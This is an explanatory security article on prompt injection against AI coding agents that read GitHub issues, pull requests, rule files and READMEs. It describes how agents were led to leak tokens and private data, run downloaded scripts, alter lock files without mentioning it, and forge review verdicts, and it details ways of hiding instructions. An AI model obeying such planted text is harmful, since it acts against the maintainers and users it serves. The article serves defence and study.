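# Public contributions to open source projects as an attack surface for coding agents

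## How public contributions reach AI agents

Open source projects accept contributions from strangers. On GitHub, anyone with a free account can report a bug, propose a change or comment on someone else's proposal. Many projects now let AI agents read these contributions to sort bug reports, review proposed code or write fixes. The agents often hold credentials and can run commands, so a stranger's text can steer software that acts with the project's authority.

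### Issues, pull requests and merging

A project's code is stored in a repository, which contains the files and the full history of their changes. Maintainers are the people authorized to accept changes into the project. An issue is a post on the repository's public tracker with a title, a body and a comment thread, and filing one doesn't change any code.

To propose code, an outsider makes a fork (their own copy of the repository), edits the files there, and opens a fork pull request, which asks the maintainers to add the edits to the original. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, and approve the proposal or ask for more work. If a maintainer merges it, the edits become part of the project and reach everyone who installs the next release. The outsider's files are not part of the project before the merge, but automation usually starts as soon as the pull request or issue appears,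 long before any maintainer has looked at it.

### Workflows and their credentials

Most projects test proposed changes automatically, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Projects on GitHub automate this and other tasks with workflows, which are jobs defined in a repository file and started by events such as a new issue or pull request. Each job runs on a runner, a temporary machine that GitHub usually supplies. Workflow authors usually build some of the steps from ready-made components called actions, and AI companies also distribute their agents as actions.

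A job needs credentials to do anything beyond reading. GitHub issues a repository token (GITHUB_TOKEN) before each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. This short lifetime gives limited protection, because an attacker who gains influence over a running job can use the token while it is still valid. Projects also store secrets, such as the key that publishes a release to a package registry. A step receives a secret only if the workflow file passes it explicitly, as Microsoft's *Use secrets in a workflow* explains, so whoever writes the file decides which secrets each step can use.

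Fork pull requests get special treatment. To protect public repositories, GitHub (2021) ran their workflows with a read-only token and no secrets, which made ordinary chores such as labelling or commenting on a pull request very difficult. GitHub's remedy was a second event setting, `pull_request_target`, the chief example of a privileged trigger: it runs a workflow with the project's own credentials even when an outsider caused the event. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* sets out how the two differ for a pull request from a fork:

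| | Ordinary trigger (`pull_request`) | Privileged trigger (`pull_request_target`) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The outsider's change, merged with the project on a trial basis | The project's default branch |
| Code the job fetches by default | The same trial merge | The project's default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can read and write |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

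Suppose a small library that reads calendar files stores its publishing key as a secret, and a stranger opens a pull request that edits one source file and the build script. Under the ordinary trigger, the test workflow runs the stranger's build script on a disposable machine, with a read-only token and no access to the publishing key. The script can therefore do no harm beyond wasting some computing time.

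Suppose the library also has a workflow on the privileged trigger that labels new pull requests. The workflow has a write token and could receive the publishing key, but it runs only the project's own code and treats the stranger's title and description as data. Then a maintainer who wants to run tests that need a credential adds a step that fetches the stranger's version and runs its build script. After that change, anyone with an account can run commands that could access the publishing key.

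Security engineers call this a "pwn request". *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) traces several compromises of Python packages to privileged triggers. It notes that the maintainers were not careless, since the unsafe version of a workflow file differs from the safe one by a single line. Workflows triggered by new comments carry the same risk. In April 2026, a workflow in the elementary-data project inserted comment text directly into a shell script. With one crafted comment, an attacker added a malicious file to the repository and tagged a new release, which the project's automation then built and published.

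GitHub has been restricting the `pull_request_target` trigger. In June 2026, it made its standard checkout step refuse a fork's code in workflows started by this trigger (GitHub, 2026). *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (GitHub, 2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger altogether unless a policy allows it. Neither change covers workflows started by a comment.

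All of these attacks depend on a machine executing the outsider's code or pasting the outsider's text into a command. GitHub therefore advises anyone who must use the privileged trigger to make sure the job only inspects the submission as data. This is enough for a labelling script, but not if the maintainer of the calendar library replaces the script with a language model, because a model can follow instructions in the description it is inspecting.

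### Four kinds of agent

A coding agent, broadly defined, is a language model with tools that reads repository content and acts on it, for example by running commands or writing code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) divides these agents by role, because the role largely determines what an agent reads and what it can do.

Triage agents read the title and body of newly filed issues, then apply labels, look for duplicates, set a priority or post an answer. They can have broader permissions than these clerical tasks suggest. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested AI workflows in throwaway repositories, mostly using the versions their vendors publish. Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage did not restrict the agent's tools and let accounts without write access start it.

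Code review agents read a pull request's description and changed lines, usually with the surrounding files, and post comments. Some may also approve the change or request further work. Anthropic's example for this role restricted the agent much more than its triage example did, allowing it to do little beyond viewing the pull request and commenting on it.

CI agents run inside a workflow with access to a shell and the job's environment, which often contains tokens and secrets. A typical task is to fix a failing test, and the agent reads build logs and test output as well as code to do it.

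Nakibly and Babo use "coding agent" only for the remaining kind, which writes changes from start to finish. Some of these agents run in the cloud and pick up issues that a maintainer assigns to them, while others are assistants in a developer's editor. An assistant may run without a workflow and fetch issues through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, using a credential that gives access to every repository the developer can see, including private ones.

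Some real deployments combine these categories. The published GitHub example for Cline, another coding agent, answers issues like a triage agent but has the powers of a CI agent. It responds to any comment that mentions it, regardless of who wrote the comment, and gives the agent unrestricted tools.

In September 2026, a GitHub code search by Isbarov and colleagues returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex action, and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI action. A May 2026 survey, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, found Claude Code Action in 5,212 workflows. Claude Code Action was the most common product in both, but one count came from a raw code search and the other from a curated sample, so the difference between them doesn't measure four months' growth.

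GitHub also has its own format, GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which a maintainer describes the agent's task in ordinary prose and specifies its trigger, permissions and allowed outputs. GitHub made it generally available on October 28, 2026. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset from November 2026, covers 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 repositories, with 4.1 million run records.

These numbers don't measure how many agents a stranger can reach. Some workflows may let only maintainers trigger the agent, or may run on a nightly schedule, and file counts miss the assistants in developers' editors. Of the ten AI actions the May survey found in wide use, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had explicit controls on who may call the agent. With the other eight, a maintainer who wants to keep strangers out has to write the check into the workflow.

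A project that wants an agent to review every outside contribution automatically has a reason to use the privileged trigger. The agent needs a secret key to authenticate to the company that runs its model, and the ordinary trigger withholds secrets from fork pull requests. Google's published example workflow uses the ordinary trigger, but Isbarov and colleagues had to switch it to the privileged one, which Google documents with a security warning. Triage agents don't have this problem, because GitHub's fork restrictions apply to pull request events and not to issues.

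### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose the calendar library runs a triage agent. When a stranger files an issue, a workflow starts and assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the maintainer's description of the task ("choose a label for this issue") and the text of the issue. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and generates a continuation. If that continuation is a request to use a tool, the software around the model carries it out on the runner, with the job's credentials.

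If the issue contains a sentence that reads like another instruction to the labelling agent, that sentence appears in the same sequence as the agent's genuine instructions. If the agent follows it, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads during its work. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent.

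According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the vulnerability arises because models follow instructions in text, which makes them useful, but cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separate channel for input.

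One defense is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. But the markers are also text, so an attacker can type a closing marker to make the text after it appear trusted. When Nakibly and Babo used language models to search GitHub for hidden instructions, they wrapped each sample in markers, removed forged copies of those markers, and told the model never to follow instructions inside them. Such measures make a model less likely to obey, as does training. Several recent models refused every attempt at theft or a false approval that Isbarov and colleagues planted in pull request descriptions and issues. But refusal is only a tendency of the model, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Some models that refused an instruction in a description followed it when it was in a file that the agent's software loads as the project's own guidance,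 an attack known as configuration-file injection.

Willison's test for whether an agent is dangerous to expose does not depend on the model's behaviour. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send information out. Willison's example is an early GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol, which supplied all three in one tool. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open the user's private repositories, and create pull requests that made the private material public.

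An agent in a workflow easily meets all three conditions. The repository token and the model key are private data, and the issue is untrusted content. The agent can send data out through the public comments it posts as part of its normal job, a route people tend to overlook. Cutting off the network does not close this route. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, the infrastructure blocked attempts to send data to outside servers, but a reviewing agent still put a working repository token in a pull request comment.

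The test covers only theft, but an agent reviewing code can do harm without leaking anything. An outsider can persuade it to overlook a flaw in the submitted code. This is judgment manipulation, and it works even if the agent has no access to secrets or a shell. If a maintainer relies on that review, the flaw goes into the next release.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Any assistant that reads email or web pages faces indirect prompt injection, but repositories differ from these sources in who writes the text and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo compare issues with the README, the introductory file on a project's front page. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. But any account can write issues, pull requests and comments, which the maintainers' own agents then read. Security researchers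 call an agent exploited this way a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The attacker also has advantages over the author of a malicious web page. Filing an issue can itself start the agent, without anyone having to visit a page, so the attacker can choose when the agent runs and repeat the attack as often as the project's limits allow. In a public repository the workflow file is also public, so the attacker can study the agent's task, tools and permissions beforehand. The attack may also harm many more people than the maintainers. For example, the compromise of Cline in February 2026 began with an issue title and ended with an unauthorised release of its package.

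A stranger can file an issue but cannot change the code. GitHub's permission system does not enforce that limit when an agent acts on the issue, because it checks the permissions of the agent's token, not those of the stranger's account. A project can require a maintainer to approve each outsider's workflow run before it starts, which keeps the agent from reading anything until a person has looked at it. But the agent then no longer runs unattended, which is why many projects installed it, and once the maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials.

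## Listing what outsiders can write and which agents read it

An agent usually reads more than the message that started it. To judge how exposed an agent is, a maintainer needs to list every text that can reach it and who could have written each one.

| Channel | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and bodies | Any account | The project's triage agents, coding agents assigned to the issue, maintainers' own assistants | The project, plus any private repository the assistant can open |
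| Comments | Any account that can see the repository | Agents that start on a comment or a mention, agents revising a pull request | The project |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Any account | Review agents, assistants of the people reviewing | The project and the reviewer |
| Changed files, including tests and build scripts | Any account, through a fork | Review agents, and CI agents that also read the resulting logs | The project, and its users after a merge |
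| Branch and file names | Any account, through a fork | Agents whose workflow copies the names into a prompt or command | The project |
| Agent instruction files | Maintainers, outsiders through a pull request, authors of shared rule collections | The agent reviewing the pull request, then every developer's assistant after a merge | The project and everyone who works on a copy of it |
| READMEs and other documentation | Maintainers, and outsiders whose edits they merge | Visitors' agents | The visitor |

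Several of these channels usually end up in the same prompt. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, Copilot code review combines the changed code, the pull request's title and body, and any custom instructions the maintainers have written. Copilot's cloud agent, which writes code in a temporary environment, can start from an issue, a pull request comment or a chat message, and accepts images as well as text. Because a prompt can mix the maintainers' instructions with a stranger's text, the project should trust the whole prompt no more than its least trusted part.

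Restricting who can start an agent doesn't shorten the list of outsider-written text it may read. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with write access can start the Copilot cloud agent. But when a maintainer assigns it an issue written by an outsider, the agent still reads the outsider's text.

Outsiders' text can also reach an agent through an intermediary. Nakibly and Babo found a small Discord game bot that files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then implements. One user requested a new command and added hidden text saying the command should secretly award that user a million points. The user needed no GitHub account, so a check on the issue author's standing in the project would not have covered the person who made the request.

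### Who writes and who reads

The first and last rows of the table show the reversal described in the previous section, where a planted issue threatens the project but a planted README threatens its visitors. Most maintainers face both risks because their agents install other people's packages and read the included documentation.

In some cases, a repository's owner or maintainers write the text and outside contributors' agents read it. In June 2026, one account targeted such agents by filing the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that picked it up to star all of the account's repositories and follow the account before fixing anything. Pull request templates also reach contributors' agents, usually harmlessly. GitHub copies a project's template into each new pull request, so a contributor's agent reads the maintainers' text when it fills in the form.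 The OpenHands projects use their templates to tell agents to leave one section for a human to complete.

### Text that only the agent sees

Contributors write issues, comments and descriptions in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub converts into a formatted page. The maintainer reads the page, but most agents receive the Markdown source, which can contain text that the page doesn't show.

An issue filed against Google's Gemini CLI in July 2026 looked on the page like an ordinary bug report about keys containing special characters. Its source also contained a note to the project's duplicate-finding agent, with instructions to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step could expose it. Nakibly and Babo, who found the issue, tested for four ways of hiding such text. The table adds a fifth, which was used in a demonstration described below.

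| Technique | How it hides text | Effect on github.com |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Markup reserved for notes that a browser never displays | Hidden |
| Invisible Unicode | Characters without a visible shape spell out or encode a message | Hidden, though GitHub warns about it in files |
| Coloured mathematical notation | The text takes the colour of the page background | Hidden |
| CSS styling | Style rules shrink the text to nothing or switch off its display | Visible, because GitHub removes inline styles |
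| Image markup | The text is in an attribute of an image element | Hidden in an August 2025 test |

CSS can still hide text in a README from developers who read it outside GitHub, because package registries, documentation sites and editor previews display the same file and may apply the styles that GitHub removes. Text inside a code block is never hidden this way, because GitHub displays it character by character.

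Researchers have given invisible Unicode the most attention. One block of the Unicode standard contains an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, so a writer can spell out a sentence that takes up no space on the page. Other invisible characters can encode data or change the order in which text appears. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), a Pillar Security report on poisoned rule files, contains in its own reference list an invisible instruction for any model that reads the page to print emoji and add a joke about getting hacked.

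In May 2025, GitHub (2025) began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode and advised readers to open them in an editor that displays the characters. The warning will also appear on many harmless files. When Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in 1,777 popular READMEs, almost all were legitimate parts of emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Only one README contained an instruction for visiting agents to praise a named contributor.

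HTML comments are much more common. They need no special characters, and they don't stand out, because templates and bots already add many of them to repositories. A maintainer with time for only one check should look for HTML comments written by outsiders. Deleting every HTML comment would also remove the notes that some projects write for their own agents.

Hiding malicious instructions matters most when a person reads the text before the agent does. If a maintainer must read an issue before assigning it to an agent, visible instructions would probably reveal the attack. A triage agent that runs when the issue is opened will read visible instructions as readily as hidden ones, so hiding them mainly keeps people from noticing and deleting the issue afterwards. Closing the issue doesn't remove the risk, because any agent that later searches old issues can still read it.

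### Early attacks through issues and descriptions

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the experiment behind the GitHub server example in the previous section. The researchers created a test user with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects. The user ran Anthropic's Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub through the official Model Context Protocol server. An outsider could file issues on the public repository but not see the private ones.

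The researchers then planted an issue disguised as a suggestion for making the project's author better known. Willison quoted its text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. When the user asked the agent to look at the game's open issues, Claude 4 Opus read the planted one, opened the private repositories, and copied information from them into a new pull request on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

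Every request used access the user had granted. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix this through the server alone, and recommended a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. By default, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call, but many users choose to allow all calls and stop reviewing them.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. This blocks a common route for stolen keys, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Invariant's leak, since a salary and a travel plan don't look like access keys.

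That same month, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* showed that an issue could also corrupt the code a project ships. The security company built a small web application and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French translations. The request was reasonable, so a maintainer would naturally assign it to Copilot's coding agent.

GitHub already removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, so the researchers hid their instructions in image markup, which GitHub didn't display and only partly removed. The hidden text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user had given extra requirements and the agent had agreed to them. The agent could not tell this invented exchange from a real one.

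Copilot followed the hidden text and downloaded and ran a script while installing the translation package. The agent's firewall allowed the download because its list of permitted addresses included GitHub's file servers, which hosted the script. The script changed the project's lock file, which records the exact version and source of each dependency, so that one legitimate package would come from an address the attacker controlled. Copilot then opened a pull request that added the translations and didn't mention the script. Once the project merged and deployed the pull request, the attacker could run commands on the application's server.

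The attack still depended on people assigning the issue and merging the result. The researchers therefore made the issue look harmless on the page and targeted the lock file, because programmers rarely review changes to it and even more rarely check each address. Requiring someone to approve the agent's work would have helped only if that person had read the lock file changes.

Pull request descriptions can endanger a reader who asks an assistant about them. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security hid instructions in HTML comments in a description, and Copilot Chat, GitHub's question-answering assistant, read and followed them. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz obtained cloud access keys and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities from private repositories, and could influence the answers that other users received. eSecurity Planet's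 *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* explains that the assistant had the permissions of whoever was asking, so a stranger could use hidden instructions to reach everything that reader could open. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

Fixing one product hasn't ended the problem. Underhill (July 2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other development platform, could lead coding agents to use a developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

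Newer models resist planted instructions better. Nakibly and Babo took 43 attacks posted on GitHub and replayed them offline against five models from 2026. Each model had mock tools, so the researchers could record what it tried to do without running anything. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never followed a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in eight cases. In seven of those it was acting as a triage agent, a job for which small, fast models are a natural choice because it runs on every new issue.

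Opus refused to answer 22 of the 43 items, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. The replay tested the models less severely than a determined attacker would, because the researchers took one response from each model and didn't adapt the attacks to the models. The Trail of Bits team, by contrast, first probed how Copilot arranged its prompt and then wrote their text to fit.

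### Instruction files

Many coding agents load standing guidance from a file in the repository, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or, in the editor Cursor, a rule file. Maintainers use these files to describe a project's conventions, and developers copy them from public collections much as they copy code. An attacker who gets text into one of these files doesn't need to disguise it as part of a bug report, because the agent treats the file's contents as instructions.

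Karliner demonstrated this in March 2025 with a rule file that appeared to contain ordinary advice on writing web pages. Invisible Unicode characters in the file carried a second set of instructions. When a developer asked Cursor for a simple web page, Cursor generated one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply didn't mention the script. The same approach worked in GitHub Copilot.

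A poisoned rule file lasts longer than a poisoned issue. Once merged, it affects every later session by anyone working on the project, and anyone who forks the repository copies it too. Karliner lists pull requests to popular projects, starter templates and advice forums as ways for such a file to spread. At the time, reviewers on GitHub could not see the hidden characters in the file.

Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility and did not change its position after receiving a fuller demonstration. GitHub also said at first that users must review Copilot's suggestions, but seven weeks later it introduced a warning about hidden Unicode.

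*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often editors follow a poisoned rule file. The researchers wrote 314 payloads, each meant to make the editor run a particular command, based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The payloads included searching for passwords, creating user accounts and sending files elsewhere. For each test, the researchers added one payload to a genuine rule file, opened a real open source project, and asked the editor to tidy the code according to the rules.

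When Cursor chose its own model, it ran commands matching the attacker's intent in 67% to 84% of cases, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the rate ranged from 41% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83% for Cursor in that mode, and was 52% for Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet. The editor mattered as well as the model, since both models ran such commands more often in Cursor than in Copilot.

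The often-quoted 84% is therefore the highest result for one product on one project. The researchers also turned on automatic approval, so no person could reject a command, and they ran each test once. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the payload, even if the command did not finish. This inflated the figure only a little, because a manual check found that about 90% of the successes carried out the whole action.

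The wording of the planted instruction had a much larger effect. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, changing what the developer typed made little difference, but when the researchers removed most of the framing that made the planted instruction look like a required part of the job, the editor obeyed it once or not at all. The percentages therefore reflect how effective one template was as much as how vulnerable the editors are.

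Requiring approval for each command is a sensible precaution, but it does not stop every attack. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues told the editor to write the harmful command into the project's source code and then run the file. The code contained the malicious pattern in 88% of 314 attempts. A developer who blocks the agent's terminal but later runs the program to test it would execute the command themselves. Vendors have also acknowledged flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let an attacker's commands run before the editor asked the user to trust the project.

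Vendors have replaced all the models in this experiment, so its percentages are not a guide to how current editors will behave. The weakness has lasted, though. In 2026 tests by Isbarov and colleagues, some models that refused an instruction in a pull request description still followed it in an instruction file. The replay of 43 attacks is not evidence that instruction files are safe, because it covered only issues and pull requests. A project that lets outsiders propose changes to these files should review them as strictly as executable code and check whether its review agent loads the project's copy of the file or the outsider's.

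### READMEs and setup instructions

Attacks in documentation are rarer because they normally need a willing maintainer. The lead developer of omron-subnet hid an encoded message in the project's README with instructions for any language model to buy a particular cryptocurrency token. The README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an AI model, contained instructions for coding agents to carry out a long sequence of downloads and training steps without asking the user for confirmation. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack too, whatever the maintainers intended, because it removes a check that protects the user.

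Documentation can also do harm without addressing an AI at all. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this in June 2026 for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. They built a repository for an invented deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running. The attack had three parts:

1. The setup notes told the reader to install the requirements and then run an initialisation command once. Many real projects ask for the same thing.
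2. The package refused to work until someone had initialised it, and its error message named the command to run.
3. That command started a script which fetched a setting from a DNS record, a public entry in the internet's naming system, and executed whatever came back.

Claude Code installed the package, encountered the error and ran the suggested command, as it would for any routine fault. The DNS record contained an instruction to open a remote shell, which gave the researchers control of the machine with the developer's permissions. They could read every key in the developer's environment and could have installed something to keep their access. The terminal displayed two lines saying that initialisation had begun and the environment was ready.

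A filter for prompt injection would find little here, because the repository contains no hidden text and no sentence telling a model to disobey anyone. The harmful command is outside the repository, and the attacker can change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the repository will be safe later.

The researchers' claim that every file in the repository passes review is too generous, because a reviewer who opened the setup script would see it execute a value fetched from the internet, which is a good reason to stop. A developer following the notes by hand could also have fallen for the trick, but the agent makes it more likely to work because it treats the error as something to fix and runs the next command before anyone has opened the script. The write-up reports one successful chain and no success rate over repeated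 runs, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script downloads. Until agents do this, a developer should open an unfamiliar project in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. The same applies to a maintainer who asks an agent to reproduce a bug from a stranger's report, because reproduction steps are also setup instructions, and anyone with an account can write them.

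## Estimating how often attacks happen and who is targeted

Demonstrations show that a planted issue can take over an agent, but not how often attackers try it. The best evidence of frequency is the November 2026 census by Nakibly and Babo, which is also the source of several cases in the previous sections. It covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, plus the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. The issues and pull requests contained 43 attacks on agents, about one per 3.3 million items scanned.

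About 95 million of the items come from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. The rest come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which extends the data back to August 2025 and adds comments. GH Archive now misses most GitHub activity, and in August 2026 it held about 2% as many issues as the crawl.

### How the census separated attacks from other text

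Nakibly and Babo looked for prompt injection in one month of posts by searching for 3,721 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After they set aside the output of AI review tools and anything a repository's owner had written, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. The false matches included 53 uses of ordinary English, such as "new instructions", 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 tests of software that detects injections.

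Google had the same problem in an April 2026 sweep of the public web, where most matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. A maintainer who sets up a keyword alert will also mostly get discussions of attacks. Keyword search also misses attacks written in unfamiliar wording or another language.

The census therefore searched for hidden text. Its detector extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. Two language models then classified whether the hidden text addressed an AI agent, and people reviewed what remained.

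| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Scan all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, minus the routine markers of known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Screen with a fast model, told to flag anything doubtful | 34,448 |
| Re-examine with a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Remove text from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Review every item by hand | 2,281 |

A template's hidden comments are copied into every pull request that uses it, so the contributor appears to have written them. A single line asking agents to identify themselves would be counted once for every pull request in that project and attributed to the wrong person. The researchers therefore compared the hidden text with every version of each repository's templates since August 2025. This step removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept.

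Human review changed the number of attacks even more. The models labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks. Reviewers confirmed 32 of these and found 11 more among items the models had put in a milder category. Without the reviewers, the census would have reported more than twenty times as many attacks as they found, while missing a quarter of the real ones. Raw alerts from commercial automated scanners are likely to need similar checking.

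The reviewers defined an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party, such as an outsider's instruction to a project's triage agent to skip a security check. They did not count a maintainer's instructions to the project's own agent, such as telling it to skip an issue. They also excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes labeled as tests.

### Most hidden instructions are not attacks

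| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, in which a project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that the project's other agents leave it alone |
| Content override, which steers what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A request that the team's AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Defensive text, which restricts or exposes other people's agents | 345 | 15% | A template line asking agents to name their tool and model |
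| Attack | 43 | 2% | A fake update to a labelling agent's instructions that asks for its credentials |

Some benign uses are still awkward for reviewers. One pull request to pandas-stubs, a supporting package for the Python data library pandas, contained a full implementation plan addressed to AI agents and deliberately hidden from people, so the human and the agent reviewing the pull request saw different text.

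Projects use defensive text mostly to manage agents and seldom to expose them. In the crawl, 56% of this text was instructions for agents to keep out of sections reserved for people. Only 4% was meant to expose agents, for example by asking any automated contributor to put robot emojis in the title. Three projects (OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa) wrote 69% of the defensive text.

The rate of AI-directed hidden text in new issues and pull requests more than doubled, from 7.0 findings per million in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Orchestration accounted for most of the increase. Attacks did not increase over the same period, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Eleven of the June attacks were the bait issues described earlier, which one account filed in its own repositories on a single day.

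Of the two million repositories, 107 had READMEs with hidden text for AI agents. Four of those were attacks: the omron-subnet and LLaVA-OneVision cases and a renamed copy of each. To test whether attackers preferred obscure repositories, Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks.

### What attackers want and whom they choose

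Stealing secrets was the most common aim, accounting for 19 of the 43 attacks (44%). The attackers typically hid instructions for an agent to print its environment variables, read files of stored passwords, or send the repository token to an outside server.

Another 16 attacks (37%) tried to get the agent to do an extra task, such as starring the attacker's repositories or adding a secret benefit to a game. That share overstates how many people try this, because 11 of the 16 were the bait issues from one account.

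The remaining eight (19%) tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework project, a hidden note contained a false claim that the issue had already passed review and an instruction for the triage agent to output the values that the project's gate checks. Three issues in Microsoft's Azure software kit for JavaScript imitated triage instructions to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change. Withholding secrets from the agent doesn't prevent these attacks because they manipulate its judgment.

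Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran: 17 were aimed at triage agents, five at CI agents and two at review agents. The other 19 were written for any agent that read them. Six companies known for AI or cloud services (Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic) owned the repositories in 19 of the 43 cases, including all 17 attacks on triage agents. These companies' projects adopted AI triage early and in public.

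Nine attacks used the real names of the target agent's tools or output fields. These names appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attackers had evidently read those first. All nine targeted triage agents in Google's or Microsoft's repositories. Seven tried to forge a verdict, which is hard to do without knowing which field the gate checks.

Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack and only two were less than a month old, so a rule against new accounts would have stopped few of them. Author association, GitHub's record of an account's relation to a project, distinguishes the attackers better. Apart from 13 attacks posted by repository owners and one from an account since deleted, every attack came from an account with no association with the project, though most first bug reports do too.

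Most attackers put their hidden text after a plausible visible report, often a short bug description or a typo fix. Maintainers rarely removed it. When Nakibly and Babo fetched the 43 items again on November 10, 2026, 34 still contained the attack, one had changed, and eight were gone. Seven of the eight were bait issues that disappeared when their author deleted the repositories. Microsoft's wassette was the only targeted project that had removed the item. Several other maintainers had only closed the issue, which leaves the attack readable.

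### Why the average misleads a prominent project

Google's Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks, one on March 7, 2026, two on July 29 and one on August 19. By a rough calculation, that is far more than expected at the average rate of one attack per 3.3 million items.

1. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, as GitHub's *issue event types* explains. The latest number is therefore a ceiling on how many the project has ever received. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a pull request numbered 29,565 in mid-October.
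2. At the average rate, 29,565 items would contain about 0.009 attacks (29,565 ÷ 3.3 million).
3. Four attacks in at most 29,565 items is at least one per 7,400, or about 450 times the average.

The average includes comments, which GitHub's numbering leaves out. The crawl alone, which has no comments, contains 32 attacks in 95 million items, an average of about one per 3 million. Gemini CLI had three attacks in those four months. Even dividing those three by all the issues and pull requests in the project's history gives a rate about 300 times the average.

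Gemini CLI was attacked four times, compared with the 0.01 attacks expected at the average rate. It is an extreme example because it is the most frequently attacked repository in the data, and one person may have posted both of the July attacks. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for a difference this large.

The average is so low because most of the 142.7 million items are in repositories where an attacker has little to gain, many of which probably have no agent. The number of attacks per item that an agent reads would be more useful, but nobody knows how many of these items any agent read. For a well-known project with a public triage agent, attempts per year is a better measure, and Gemini CLI had at least four attempts in the 13 months of data. Small projects are attacked too. Twelve of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist have fewer than ten stars, though these are mostly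 the bait account's own repositories and personal projects whose owners use coding agents.

### What the count leaves out

The census counts only hidden text, so it misses visible instructions. It would not have counted the Cline compromise, which began with an issue title. It also doesn't cover commit messages, code or agent instruction files.

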